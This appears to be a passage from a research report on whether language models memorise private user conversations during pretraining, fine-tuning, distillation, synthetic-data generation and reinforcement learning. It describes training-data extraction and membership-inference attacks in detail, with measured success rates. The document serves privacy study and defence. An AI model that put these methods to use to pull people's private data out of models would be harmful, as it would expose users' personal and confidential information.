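A passage's position in a document may also affect how well a model memorises it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights recalled repeated book excerpts much better near the beginning than at randomly chosen points. A confidential detail in the first lines of a contract that users often paste could therefore be easier to extract than one on page five.

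Older results make it seem more settled than it is whether a model can memorise text from a single exposure. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) shows that large models can memorise a sequence after seeing it once, and that training them to memorise random sequences reduces the number of exposures they need to memorise new ones. These conditions favour memorisation more than a pretraining run does, where a memo is mixed in with trillions of other tokens. The result is still a concern for access keys, because they are also random sequences.

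### Detecting a text without being able to extract it

Membership inference gives a more sensitive test, because a model can treat a text slightly differently after training on it without being able to write it out. Researchers usually report the success of an attack as an AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wei and colleagues ran several standard attacks on their 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. The best result for each number of copies was:

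| Copies in training | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The near-random scores for one copy might only show that the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using a much stronger attack that takes more compute. The attack compares the target model with reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not. They used 128 reference models for each attack and trained more than 4,000 models in total on web text, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights.

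Even this attack stayed below an AUC of 0.7 at every model size when the models passed over the data once and the amount of data grew in proportion to the model. It scored only 0.55 on the 1-billion-weight model. A second pass made texts easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it, which is the same amount of training. Texts seen late in training were also easier to detect.

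The same experiments show that a text can be detectable as training data but very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently labelled as training data for one model, 713 were. The researchers estimated that someone would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of getting the model to write 50 tokens of even the easiest of those 713.

If a model was trained on a conversation only once, a competitor would struggle to establish from the model's outputs that the engineer's memo was in the training data, and the engineer would struggle just as much to prove that the company had trained on it.

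### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise in total. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information, and none helps to predict another, so the models could lower their loss only by memorising. As the researchers added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

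They then trained models on real web text that they had carefully deduplicated. The models memorised individual passages until they roughly reached their capacity for memorisation. After that, they increasingly relied on patterns shared by many texts, and their predictions for unseen text improved. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

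At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. That leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token, so the model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of its training text. The estimate of 3.6 bits comes from much smaller models and is a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data, but neither point changes the conclusion by much.

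However, a small average doesn't protect any particular text. The engineer's 120-bit access key would use up the capacity of only about 33 weights, so a model could still memorise it even though it lacks the capacity to memorise most of its training data.

Books show how uneven memorisation can be. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. As a control, they tested books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage from these books came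 close to the threshold.

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, but only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained them. For 43% of the Harry Potter text, it had at least a 50% chance of producing the passage on each try. Given the book's first few words, it also wrote out a nearly exact copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, less than 0.4% of the text had even a 1% chance of being produced on each try.

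Longer prompts again revealed more. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Testing with short prompts can therefore greatly understate the risk from someone who already has a long piece of the text, such as a former employee with an old draft of a contract.

### Conversations in pretraining and in fine-tuning

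Most conversations resemble *Sandman Slim* more than Harry Potter, since nobody quotes them across the web. A conversation used in pretraining will usually appear once or a few times among trillions of tokens, and the model is unlikely to be able to reproduce it. *Hubble* found that 16 copies in 100 billion tokens were enough to expose a biography. The same proportion of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would be more than 900 copies. The comparison is crude, because larger models need fewer copies and text seen late in training is more likely to be memorised, but it shows roughly how much a large dataset dilutes a single conversation.

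Parts of conversations repeat much more often than whole conversations. People paste the same contract template or style guide into many chats, and their emails end with the same signature and legal notice. Memorising a standard disclaimer does little harm, but a signature can contain a name, an employer and a phone number. If the engineer pastes the memo into ten chats to ask ten different questions, the company has ten copies of the access key. A coding assistant that reads the same configuration file every working day could add hundreds more. Each copy is surrounded by different text, so a filter that looks for duplicate conversations could keep them all.

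Supervised fine-tuning dilutes each example much less than pretraining does. Its datasets contain thousands or millions of examples instead of trillions of tokens, and developers often train on them several times. It also comes after pretraining, so there is less later training to weaken what the model has memorised. If developers mask the user's turns, however, the risk of memorisation applies only to the replies.

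Developers also have a reason to keep fine-tuning until the model has memorised its examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on long worked solutions to reasoning problems. After 16 passes, the model predicted the tokens of its training examples almost perfectly, whether it had 200 examples or 3,200. Its scores on reasoning tests kept improving until about that point. For the same number of training steps, many passes over 200 examples gave better results than one pass over a larger set. The memorisation test supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, which made the task easier than reproducing a whole solution unaided. But a company that applied this method to a few thousand selected conversations would be training its model to memorise them.

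Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many times a personal detail must appear in fine-tuning data before it can be extracted from the model. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples, to which they added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. Training made three passes over the data. They then prompted each model with the text that had preceded each detail and checked whether the detail appeared in the output.

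At least half of the details that appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, or 30 times over the three passes, could be extracted from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 copies, and VaultGemma 1B, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy, did not reach it even at 50. So a number of copies that is safe for one model may not be safe for another of the same size. One of the fine-tuning tasks was to list the personal details in a text, which probably made these models more likely to output them than a typical chatbot. But the models are also very small by current standards, and larger models generally need fewer copies to memorise a detail.

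None of these experiments used real conversations between people and chatbots. The closest data are the PersonaChat dialogues in *Hubble*, in which the speakers play assigned characters. Wei and colleagues gave the speakers random usernames and tested whether the model could match usernames to characters. Given a username and ten possible characters, the model did little better than chance, even though it had memorised the dialogues. Given a character and ten possible usernames, it was right up to 34% of the time for dialogues with 64 copies. A model of this size can therefore memorise what someone wrote without being able to answer questions about that person reliably.

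The best substitute for private chats is the Pile's collection of real emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. In their work on probabilistic extraction, Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from it on the Pythia models. With greedy decoding, they could extract 0.8% of the examples from the 1-billion-weight model and 3.1% from the 12-billion-weight one. With unlimited tries, the figure for the larger model rose to 16%. People quote earlier messages when they reply to emails, so many passages probably appeared several times, which makes the emails a poor guide to chats in that respect.

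The developers of Olmo 3 published both the model and its training data, including the *WildChat* prompts, so researchers could test directly how much of those conversations it reproduces. For a commercial chatbot, only the company has the conversations needed for this test.

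## Does distillation filter out private text or pass it on?

How well distillation protects privacy depends on whether the student model is trained on the conversations or only the teacher is. Distillation has a reputation for protecting privacy because the student learns from the teacher's output and may never train on the original text. But a company may distil the student on the conversations themselves, giving it the engineer's memo as input and training it on the teacher's probabilities or on a new summary that the teacher writes. Alternatively, the company may train only the teacher on the conversations and then distil the student on other text.

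In most experiments, a distilled student model reproduces less of the training text word for word than an ordinarily fine-tuned model of the same size. Distillation is much less effective at hiding whether a text was in the training data, and it can pass on any private detail in the teacher's answers.

### Why soft targets weaken the pull towards exact text

Ordinary training has one correct token at each position, whereas soft distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary as its target. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, give the usual loss at one position as

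L = T² Σᵢ P(i) log [ P(i) / Q(i) ]

where P(i) is the teacher's probability for token i and Q(i) is the student's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. T is the temperature. Both models calculate their probabilities from raw scores z, called logits:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. If a teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The factor T² compensates for the smaller weight adjustments that result from a higher temperature.

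Suppose the teacher has never seen the supplier's price in the engineer's memo and gives each of its four digits a probability of 0.3. Ordinary training on the memo would push the student's probability for each digit towards 1. At 0.9 per digit, the student would write the whole price 66% of the time when prompted with the text before it. Soft distillation trains the student to match the teacher's 0.3 per digit, at which the chance of writing the whole price is 0.8%.

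This protection depends on the teacher's uncertainty and mostly disappears if the teacher has memorised the price.

### When the student trains on the conversations

Borkar and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this case, though on web pages instead of chats. They fine-tuned Pythia 12B on one million passages of 256 tokens from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text. This was the teacher. They then trained two copies of the much smaller Pythia 1.4B on the same passages, one by ordinary fine-tuning and one by soft distillation at a temperature of 2. They ran the usual memorisation test on all three models, with 50-token prompts and greedy decoding. They repeated the experiment with two other model families:

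| Teacher and student | Teacher | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12B and 1.4B | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| OLMo-2, 7B and 1B | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, 8B and 1.7B | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The distilled students also predicted unseen text better than the fine-tuned models, so weaker learning doesn't explain why they memorised less. The students still memorised less when the researchers counted near-copies as memorised, or doubled the length of the prompt and the passage. In an early experiment with pretraining data, a distilled Pythia 2.8B memorised 0.06% of the passages after five passes over them, compared with 0.27% for the ordinary Pythia model of that size.

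Very little of the teacher's own memorisation reached the Pythia student. The teacher reproduced 1,955 passages that the fine-tuned small model did not, and the distilled student reproduced only 18 of these (0.9%). The paper's introduction gives the inherited share as 2%, but this appears to be a share of everything the teacher memorised, measured on Qwen-3. In that experiment, 27% of what the student memorised was text that the teacher had memorised and the fine-tuned small model had not. This text made up about 2% of everything the Qwen-3 teacher memorised. The same calculation for Pythia gives about 0.5%. The introduction also states that the student gained 78% of the teacher's advantage in predicting new text, which again fits Qwen-3. For Pythia, the published perplexities (a measure of prediction error) give about 19%.

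Most of what the students memorised was text that is easy for any model in the same family to memorise. Of the 706 passages that the Pythia student reproduced, the teacher and the fine-tuned small model had both memorised 676. These passages compress unusually well with a standard file-compression program, which generally means that they are repetitive or formulaic. Easy passages made up a smaller share of what the OLMo-2 student (85%) and the Qwen-3 student (70%) memorised.

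An access key is a random string and hardly compresses, so if the memo appeared once in the data, a distilled student would be more likely to keep the legal notice at the bottom than the key. But FineWeb contains no duplicate passages, so these results can't show what happens to a key that appears in dozens of chats.

To explain the reduction, Borkar and colleagues examined 696 passages that the teacher and the fine-tuned small model had memorised but the distilled student had not. The fine-tuned model gave these passages a high probability even though its predictions for them were fairly uncertain overall, which they call "forced memorization". The distilled student's predictions were also uncertain, but it gave the passages a lower probability. The researchers attribute this to the KL loss, which allows a student too small to match the teacher to produce flatter probabilities.

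That can't be the full explanation, because the teacher was confident about these passages, and a confident teacher's soft targets are close to the text itself. The temperature may account for some of the difference, since at a temperature of 2 even a confident teacher's targets are less sharp. Raising the temperature reduced memorisation further.

### When the teacher writes new text

To test hard distillation, Borkar and colleagues gave the Pythia teacher the first 50 tokens of each web passage, had it write the next 206, and trained a new student on the result. This student memorised 0.07% of the original passages, the same share as with soft distillation. But it inherited 50 passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the soft-distilled student.

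The teacher usually writes something different when it continues a passage it hasn't memorised, so most of the original never reaches the student. But it reproduces the passages it has memorised, and the student trains on those words as if they were the source text. Both numbers are very small compared with a million passages, so the ratio between them is rather uncertain.

This experiment probably understates the risk for chats, because the teacher saw only the beginning of each passage and could reproduce the rest only from memory. A teacher that summarises the engineer's memo reads all 400 tokens, so it can pass on the client's name, the price and even the key without having memorised them.

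Translation is more like summarising in this respect, because the output closely follows the input. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained teacher models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in five language directions. The teachers then translated the same source sentences, and smaller student models trained on those translations. For comparison, the researchers trained models of the students' size on the original human translations.

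The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations exactly than the comparison models did, though fewer than the teachers. The increase is surprising because the students had seen only the 18.4% of the originals that their teachers reproduced. In some cases, a model gave the complete translation after reading no more than three-quarters of the source sentence, so it must have supplied the rest from memory. As a share of the exactly reproduced translations, these cases were 57% more common in the students than in the comparison models.

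Borkar and colleagues studied a different task, which is why their findings seem to contradict these. A sentence has only a few good translations, so a teacher often produces the one in its training data without having memorised it, whereas a web page can continue in many ways. Hard distillation therefore removes most of the original text from web data but keeps a good deal of it in translation data. The two studies agree about unusual examples. Dankers and Raunak found that students weren't especially likely to reproduce translations that the teacher got right only because it had trained on them. The students also reproduced very few examples that the teacher had translated with low confidence.

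The students also memorised the teachers' new text. Of the translations they completed from part of the source sentence, 59% matched the teacher's wording rather than the original. One student added a website name that appeared in the teacher's translation but not in the part of the sentence it was given. Similarly, a student could memorise the price from the teacher's new summary, even if the company had deleted the old one.

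The closest study to chat data is a small one. Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher on 10,000 instructions and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks, then trained smaller GPT-2 students on the same instructions. These are the shares of responses that the largest and smallest students reproduced:

| Training method | 760 million weights | 120 million weights |
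|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52% | 33% |
| Soft distillation | 47% | 10% |
| Hard distillation | 32% | 13% |
| Reverse-KL distillation | 9% | 6% |

Reverse KL swaps P and Q in the loss, so the loss penalizes the student most for generating text to which the teacher assigns low probability. It does little to make the student cover everything the teacher might generate.

Distillation reduced memorisation in every case, but the soft version barely helped the 760-million-weight student, possibly because Singh's soft method mixes the teacher's probabilities with the ordinary loss on the original responses. The memorisation rates are hundreds of times higher than those for web text. Some of the responses are short answers that a model can find in the material supplied with the question, and Singh did not control for correct answers of that kind. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a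 low rate on a million web pages will hold for a few thousand chats.

### Distillation hides membership poorly

An attacker may still be able to tell that a conversation was in a student's training data, even if the student can't reproduce it. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this on small models, mainly image classifiers, found that distillation gives little protection to the examples on which the student trains. An attacker who didn't have the real teacher and trained a substitute on similar images could still identify about 1% of the student's training examples while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other examples, whereas guessing with the same error rate would have identified 0.1%.

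Meta used on-policy distillation for Muse Glimmer. A newer variant of this method shows the private reference answer only to the teacher. The student still writes the text, and the teacher uses the reference answer when it supplies its probabilities. For example, a hospital could show the teacher a doctor's confidential notes while the student sees only the description of the case.

In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) trained 15 students in this way on mathematics, medical questions and programming. For each student, they tried to distinguish 512 records used in training from 512 others. Their attack reached an average AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. The attacker needs the complete record, including the private answer, and eight comparison models trained on similar data. A weaker version that used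 only the student's text, without probabilities, still scored between 0.66 and 0.85.

The study tested only whether an attacker could tell which records were used in training, and one of its results suggests that the private answers were much safer. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student model trained on mathematics problems, the probability it assigned to the reference answer was almost useless for identifying training records (AUC 0.516). Training had changed how the model wrote about these problems without making it noticeably more likely to write the reference answers. Differentially private training reduced the membership attack to chance, but also removed most of the improvement from distillation.

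If the company shows the engineer's approved summary to the teacher and only the memo to the student, a competitor with stolen copies of both documents could probably work out that the company had trained on them.

### When only the teacher trained on the conversations

If the student never sees the memo, any trace of it must come from the teacher's answers to other prompts. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attack on the student can't, in principle, succeed better than an attack on the teacher, because everything the student learns about the teacher's data comes through the teacher. They studied how much information about that data is lost during distillation.

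Researchers trained teacher and student models on separate sets of images, shopping records and hospital records, as well as Wikipedia text. On average, distillation made the teacher's training examples harder to identify, but it protected the most exposed examples much less. For 5% of those, the accuracy of the attack used to identify them fell by less than 8 percentage points on images, 5 on shopping records and 4 on hospital records.

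In one case, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using only a model's predictions for ten other pictures. Eight of the ten didn't show birds, but many had similar red colouring, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to label them as birds. The student then learned from those labels. The leak was worse when the teacher's and student's training sets shared near-duplicates, which matters for chats because a template that many people paste is likely to appear in both.

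In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) studied the question in language models. They split 11,000 of the Databricks examples in half, trained teachers from three model families on one half, and distilled students on the other half using six methods. The best attacks on the teachers had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98. Attacks on the students were weaker, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the distillation method, but none of the methods prevented them. Smaller students leaked less but were also less useful.

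Students trained on the teacher's written answers were the most exposed when the attacker had to avoid false positives. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the teacher's answers contain sentences from its private training data, which then enter the student's training set. As in Singh's experiment, reverse KL was safer than the usual loss.

Their evidence on memorised text is harder to interpret. According to the introduction, students memorise 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorises. But the results section defines this figure as the share of samples for which student and teacher reproduce the same number of tokens, out of a maximum of 32. A sample would count even if both models got only five tokens right, so the figure isn't a rate of successful extraction.

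Zhang and colleagues also found that creative writing and brainstorming were the easiest kinds of text to identify as training data through membership inference. Student models reproduced more of the classification tasks and of the questions that come with a source text, where answers tend to be short and predictable. The same model could therefore pass an extraction test and fail a membership test.

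Borkar and colleagues found that their Pythia student had memorised 706 passages. They removed these from the student's training data and distilled again from the same teacher, which had trained on all of them. The second student memorised only four passages, none of which were among the 706. Students hardly ever memorised a passage that only the teacher had trained on.

### Recovering what the student never saw

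The theoretical study *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that soft targets can nevertheless carry memorised information about examples the student has never seen. The teachers had memorised random labels, so a student could not have inferred them from any pattern.

The simplest version involves a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear teacher has 1,000 weights and has memorised yes-or-no labels for 1,500 random examples. Each soft label reveals the teacher's exact score for one example, which gives the student one equation in the 1,000 unknown weights. A student that trains on 1,200 examples therefore has enough equations to solve for every weight. It can then correctly label the 300 examples it never saw, whereas a student trained on yes-or-no labels could only guess.

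The effect also appeared in GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 labels, then trained a student of the same design on the teacher's soft labels for 80% of the sequences. The student labelled 65% of the remaining sequences correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. When trained on only 20% of the sequences, the student labelled 21% of the rest correctly.

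This result is very different from the 18 passages in a million that Borkar and colleagues found, mostly because the set-ups differed. The GPT-2 student was as large as its teacher, trained for 200 passes at a temperature of 20, and only had to supply one label for each sequence. The Pythia student had about a ninth of its teacher's weights and had to produce 50 tokens in a row without an error. It is much harder for a small student to copy its teacher closely enough to reproduce the teacher's memorised data, and companies mostly use distillation to make small students.

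The studies also report different effects of temperature. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced exact copying, while Behrens and Zdeborová found that it increased the leak, and Jagielski and colleagues that it made membership inference slightly easier. These results are compatible because a high temperature shifts weight in training from the most likely token to less likely ones. This makes exact copying harder, but it also gives more influence to the teacher's small probabilities, which contain much of the information about what the teacher has learned. A company that raises the temperature to prevent regurgitation could therefore make its training data easier to detect.

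If only the teacher trained on the engineer's memo, a soft-distilled student would be very unlikely to write out the access key, because the key's characters are never the next tokens in the text the student trains on. The risk is more obvious with hard distillation, because the student trains directly on the private text if another user asks for a sample purchasing memo and the teacher regurgitates the engineer's. A competitor that trains its own model on a chatbot's answers could get the memo in the same way.

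### Synthetic data written from real chats

Companies can also use a model trained on private conversations to write artificial ones, then train on or publish those instead. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured how much private text leaks through such synthetic data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on film reviews or news articles that included planted canaries, then had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. They tried to work out from that dataset alone which canaries had been in the training data.

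The attack on the synthetic data did better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.7 for canaries that appeared 12 times. An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model directly reached an AUC between 0.91 and nearly 1. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed in the synthetic data as in the model.

The synthetic reviews reproduced very little of the canaries' wording. The researchers planted 50-word canaries 16 times each and counted how many of their four-word sequences appeared in the reviews. The average was 4.9 when the canary had been in the training data and 4.1 when it hadn't. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 either way. The canaries were detectable because they slightly changed how often certain words appeared next to each other.

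The more improbable a canary was, the more easily the attacker could detect it in the model itself. In the synthetic data, however, the most improbable canaries were almost undetectable, because a model asked for a film review is unlikely to write a random string. This lowers the risk that synthetic data will reveal the access key. But in most of the tests, canaries that began like an ordinary review and ended oddly were somewhat easier to detect than uniformly odd ones, probably because the model was more likely to start writing something similar. A routine memo with an access key at the end has the same structure.

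These findings apply to models that write from memory, given only a short description of what to write. If a company instead puts the engineer's memo in the prompt and asks for a similar one, the model can copy the price or the key without having memorised either. Meeus and colleagues didn't test this case. The risk depends on how well the company's instructions and filters work.

Some datasets called synthetic contain users' original prompts. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) replaces ChatGPT's answers in the WildChat collection with answers from other models but keeps what users typed "without modification". According to its impact statement, personal information may remain where WildChat's safeguards missed it. If the engineer's memo were in a dataset like this, all 400 tokens, including the key, would appear next to a newly written summary. Even if a developer masked the memo during fine-tuning,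 anyone with access to the dataset could read it.

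## Does reinforcement learning memorise the conversations it learns from?

In most experiments so far, models trained with RL have memorised far less of their data than models trained to predict the same text. RL trains a model on answers it writes itself, so a user's words become targets only if the model repeats them. Some methods that learn from users' reactions lack this protection, because they train on recorded answers or on the user's own corrections.

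### What the update reinforces

Fine-tuning and RL change a model's weights by similar formulas, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, set side by side. In simplified form, for a prompt x and an answer y, the updates are

Fine-tuning: ∇ log π(y | x)

RL: A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here log π(y | x) is the log-probability the model gives to the whole answer, and ∇ is its gradient, the change in the weights that raises this log-probability fastest. In fine-tuning, y comes from a dataset, while in RL the model has just written it. The A in the RL formula is the advantage, which measures how much better y scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Researchers call the model's way of answering its policy, so they call the RL formula a policy gradient.

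The four summaries of the engineer's memo scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so their advantages are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. A common version of RL, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores (0.22 here), which gives about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. If all four summaries had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the reward would have no effect on the weights.

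The memo appears in the formula only as x, the text the model reads before it answers. When the memo is in the prompt, training increases the probability of a summary that contains the client's name. But the model can already copy the name from the memo with near certainty, and the gradient for a token shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 1. Rewarding a copied detail therefore does little to store it in the weights.

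To extract the name, a stranger would need the model to produce it without the memo in the prompt. RL doesn't directly train the model to do this, but it could happen as a side effect because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

### How much can one reward convey?

A popular argument from information theory suggests that RL can hardly memorise anything. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pretraining, which learns from every token, with RL, which gets a single score at the end of an answer that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A pass-or-fail score conveys an average of at most one bit, which it reaches only when the model passes half the time. If the model passes once in 1,000 tries, the average is about 0.01 bits. The engineer's access key contains 120 bits, so a model would need at least 120 pass-or-fail rewards to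 learn it from rewards alone, and those rewards would have to depend on the key.

Engineers already rely on this argument. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to widely used training software, advises that RL needs fewer trainable weights than other methods because it extracts roughly one bit per answer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to bring a model with 8 billion weights to 91% accuracy on school maths problems while training only 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is too few to store two of the engineer's keys. Fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy.

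However, that experiment shows how little RL needs to store. Ordinary RL adjusts all the weights and could store much more. The one-bit limit also applies only to what the model learns from the reward. The update multiplies the advantage by a gradient that depends on every token of the prompt and the answer, so a single "pass" can reinforce a 10,000-token answer, including passages that had no bearing on the result.

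Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured this effect by using RL to train six open models, with up to 30 billion weights, to answer factual questions. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement, even though many of the final answers were correct. The researchers turned false statements from correctly answered questions into multiple-choice questions, to test whether later versions of the model had learned to treat them as true.

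After training, the models chose these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with only 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training data. Memorisation was almost as strong for statements that the models had retracted later in the same reasoning. A KL penalty reduced the effect by only about half a point, and a second pass over the training data didn't erase it.

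The effect was strongest for hard questions, possibly because of how GRPO calculates the advantage. If one answer in eight is correct, GRPO multiplies the update for that answer by about 2.6. If seven in eight are correct, it multiplies the update for each correct answer by only 0.4.

RL can therefore store specific content from a rewarded answer, whatever the reward was for. A model summarising the engineer's memo might quote the access key in its reasoning and leave it out of the summary, and a good score would reinforce both the reasoning and the summary. But the effect in this experiment was small, and choosing a statement from a list is easier than writing it unaided. The models had also made up these statements instead of copying them from the prompt, so the gradients were probably larger than they would be for a copied key.

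### The founding study

Pappu and colleagues carried out the first detailed study of memorisation in RLHF. They used Google's Gemini Ultra to write 6,554 Python examples about cryptography as a stand-in for customers' code. About 3,000 of these opened a file. In half of those, the researchers replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths that looked like personal data, such as a folder with someone's name and the title of a research project. Each invented path appeared in about 15 examples. The researchers labelled these examples good and the other file-opening examples bad, so that a reward model would learn to favour private-looking text.

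The researchers then compared two ways of training Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy directly on the examples. For the other, they used the examples to train a reward model, then ran RL with the same prompts but without the recorded completions. To test for memorisation, they gave each model the code around a missing section and compared its greedy output with the missing code. They counted an example as memorised if the output differed from the original by no more than a tenth and a control model hadn't produced the same text. They excluded very short completions and those the model could have copied from the prompt.

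They also tested direct preference learning on Google's Gemma models, using identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method similar to DPO.

| Training method | Ordinary code examples memorised | Planted file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, 1.8 billion weights | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model and RL, 1.8 billion weights | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, 2 billion weights | 18.2% | 0.6% |
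| IPO, 7 billion weights | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model had clearly learned its training data. It gave high scores to the good examples and low scores to the bad ones, while a reward model trained on other code could barely separate them. But the model that writes code picked up very little of what the reward model had learned.

The KL penalty might have prevented memorisation, so the researchers weakened it. The model then wrote only the # sign, which begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the ordinary examples, and the reward model had probably learned to associate them with good code. The researchers next trained a reward model only on the file-path examples and again used a weak penalty. They still found no clear case of memorisation.

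One explanation is that the policy gradient can reinforce an invented path only after the model has written it, and a model that has never seen the path is very unlikely to guess it. The same applies to the engineer's access key if the memo is used only to train the reward model.

In a separate experiment, Pappu and colleagues ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on the prompts used in RL. Even with a weak KL penalty and 70 passes over the same prompts, the model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them. A tenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, nearly doubled memorisation after 14 passes. The much larger Gemini Pro memorised slightly more, but the rate stayed below 1% on every dataset they tried, including one of ordinary instructions and answers.

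Seventy passes is a severe test, since a company with a steady supply of new conversations has little reason to reuse one that often. The study may understate the risk in other ways, because it measured only greedy output and all its RL runs used a KL penalty, which some developers leave out.

The IPO results suggest that a model can memorise about as much ordinary code from direct preference learning as from fine-tuning, though the comparison is rough because the models were different. Pappu and colleagues don't explain why the IPO model reproduced so few of the file paths, and the low figure may not apply to other private details or to DPO. If the engineer's summary were the preferred answer, its wording would be at greater risk of being memorised than in RL, but this experiment can't show whether the client's name would be too.

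### RL questions that came back word for word

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) later found that a model can reproduce its RL prompts verbatim. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, they examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with 7 billion weights that its developers had trained by RL on public maths questions. Among 100,000 outputs, they found several exact copies of training questions, each followed by reasoning and an answer.

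They also compared the probabilities of the training questions before and after RL. Many had risen, in some cases from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. For a 30-token question, that would raise the typical probability per token from 0.43 to 0.68. Even at 10⁻⁵, someone would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of seeing the whole question.

These findings are compatible with the low rates in the earlier study. The training set had 142,770 questions, so a memorisation rate of 0.5% would mean about 700 memorised questions. Barbero and colleagues give examples of exact copies but no overall rate for RL questions.

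They also don't explain why the probabilities are higher. One possibility is that the model repeats the question in its answer. In an example they print, the worked solution begins by restating the whole problem, and rewarding such a solution would reinforce the question's text too. The model may also have seen the questions in pretraining, and *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that RL can make existing memories easier to extract. Or RL on maths may have made all such questions more likely, whether or not they were in the training set. A comparison with similar questions outside the training data would help to rule out this last possibility.

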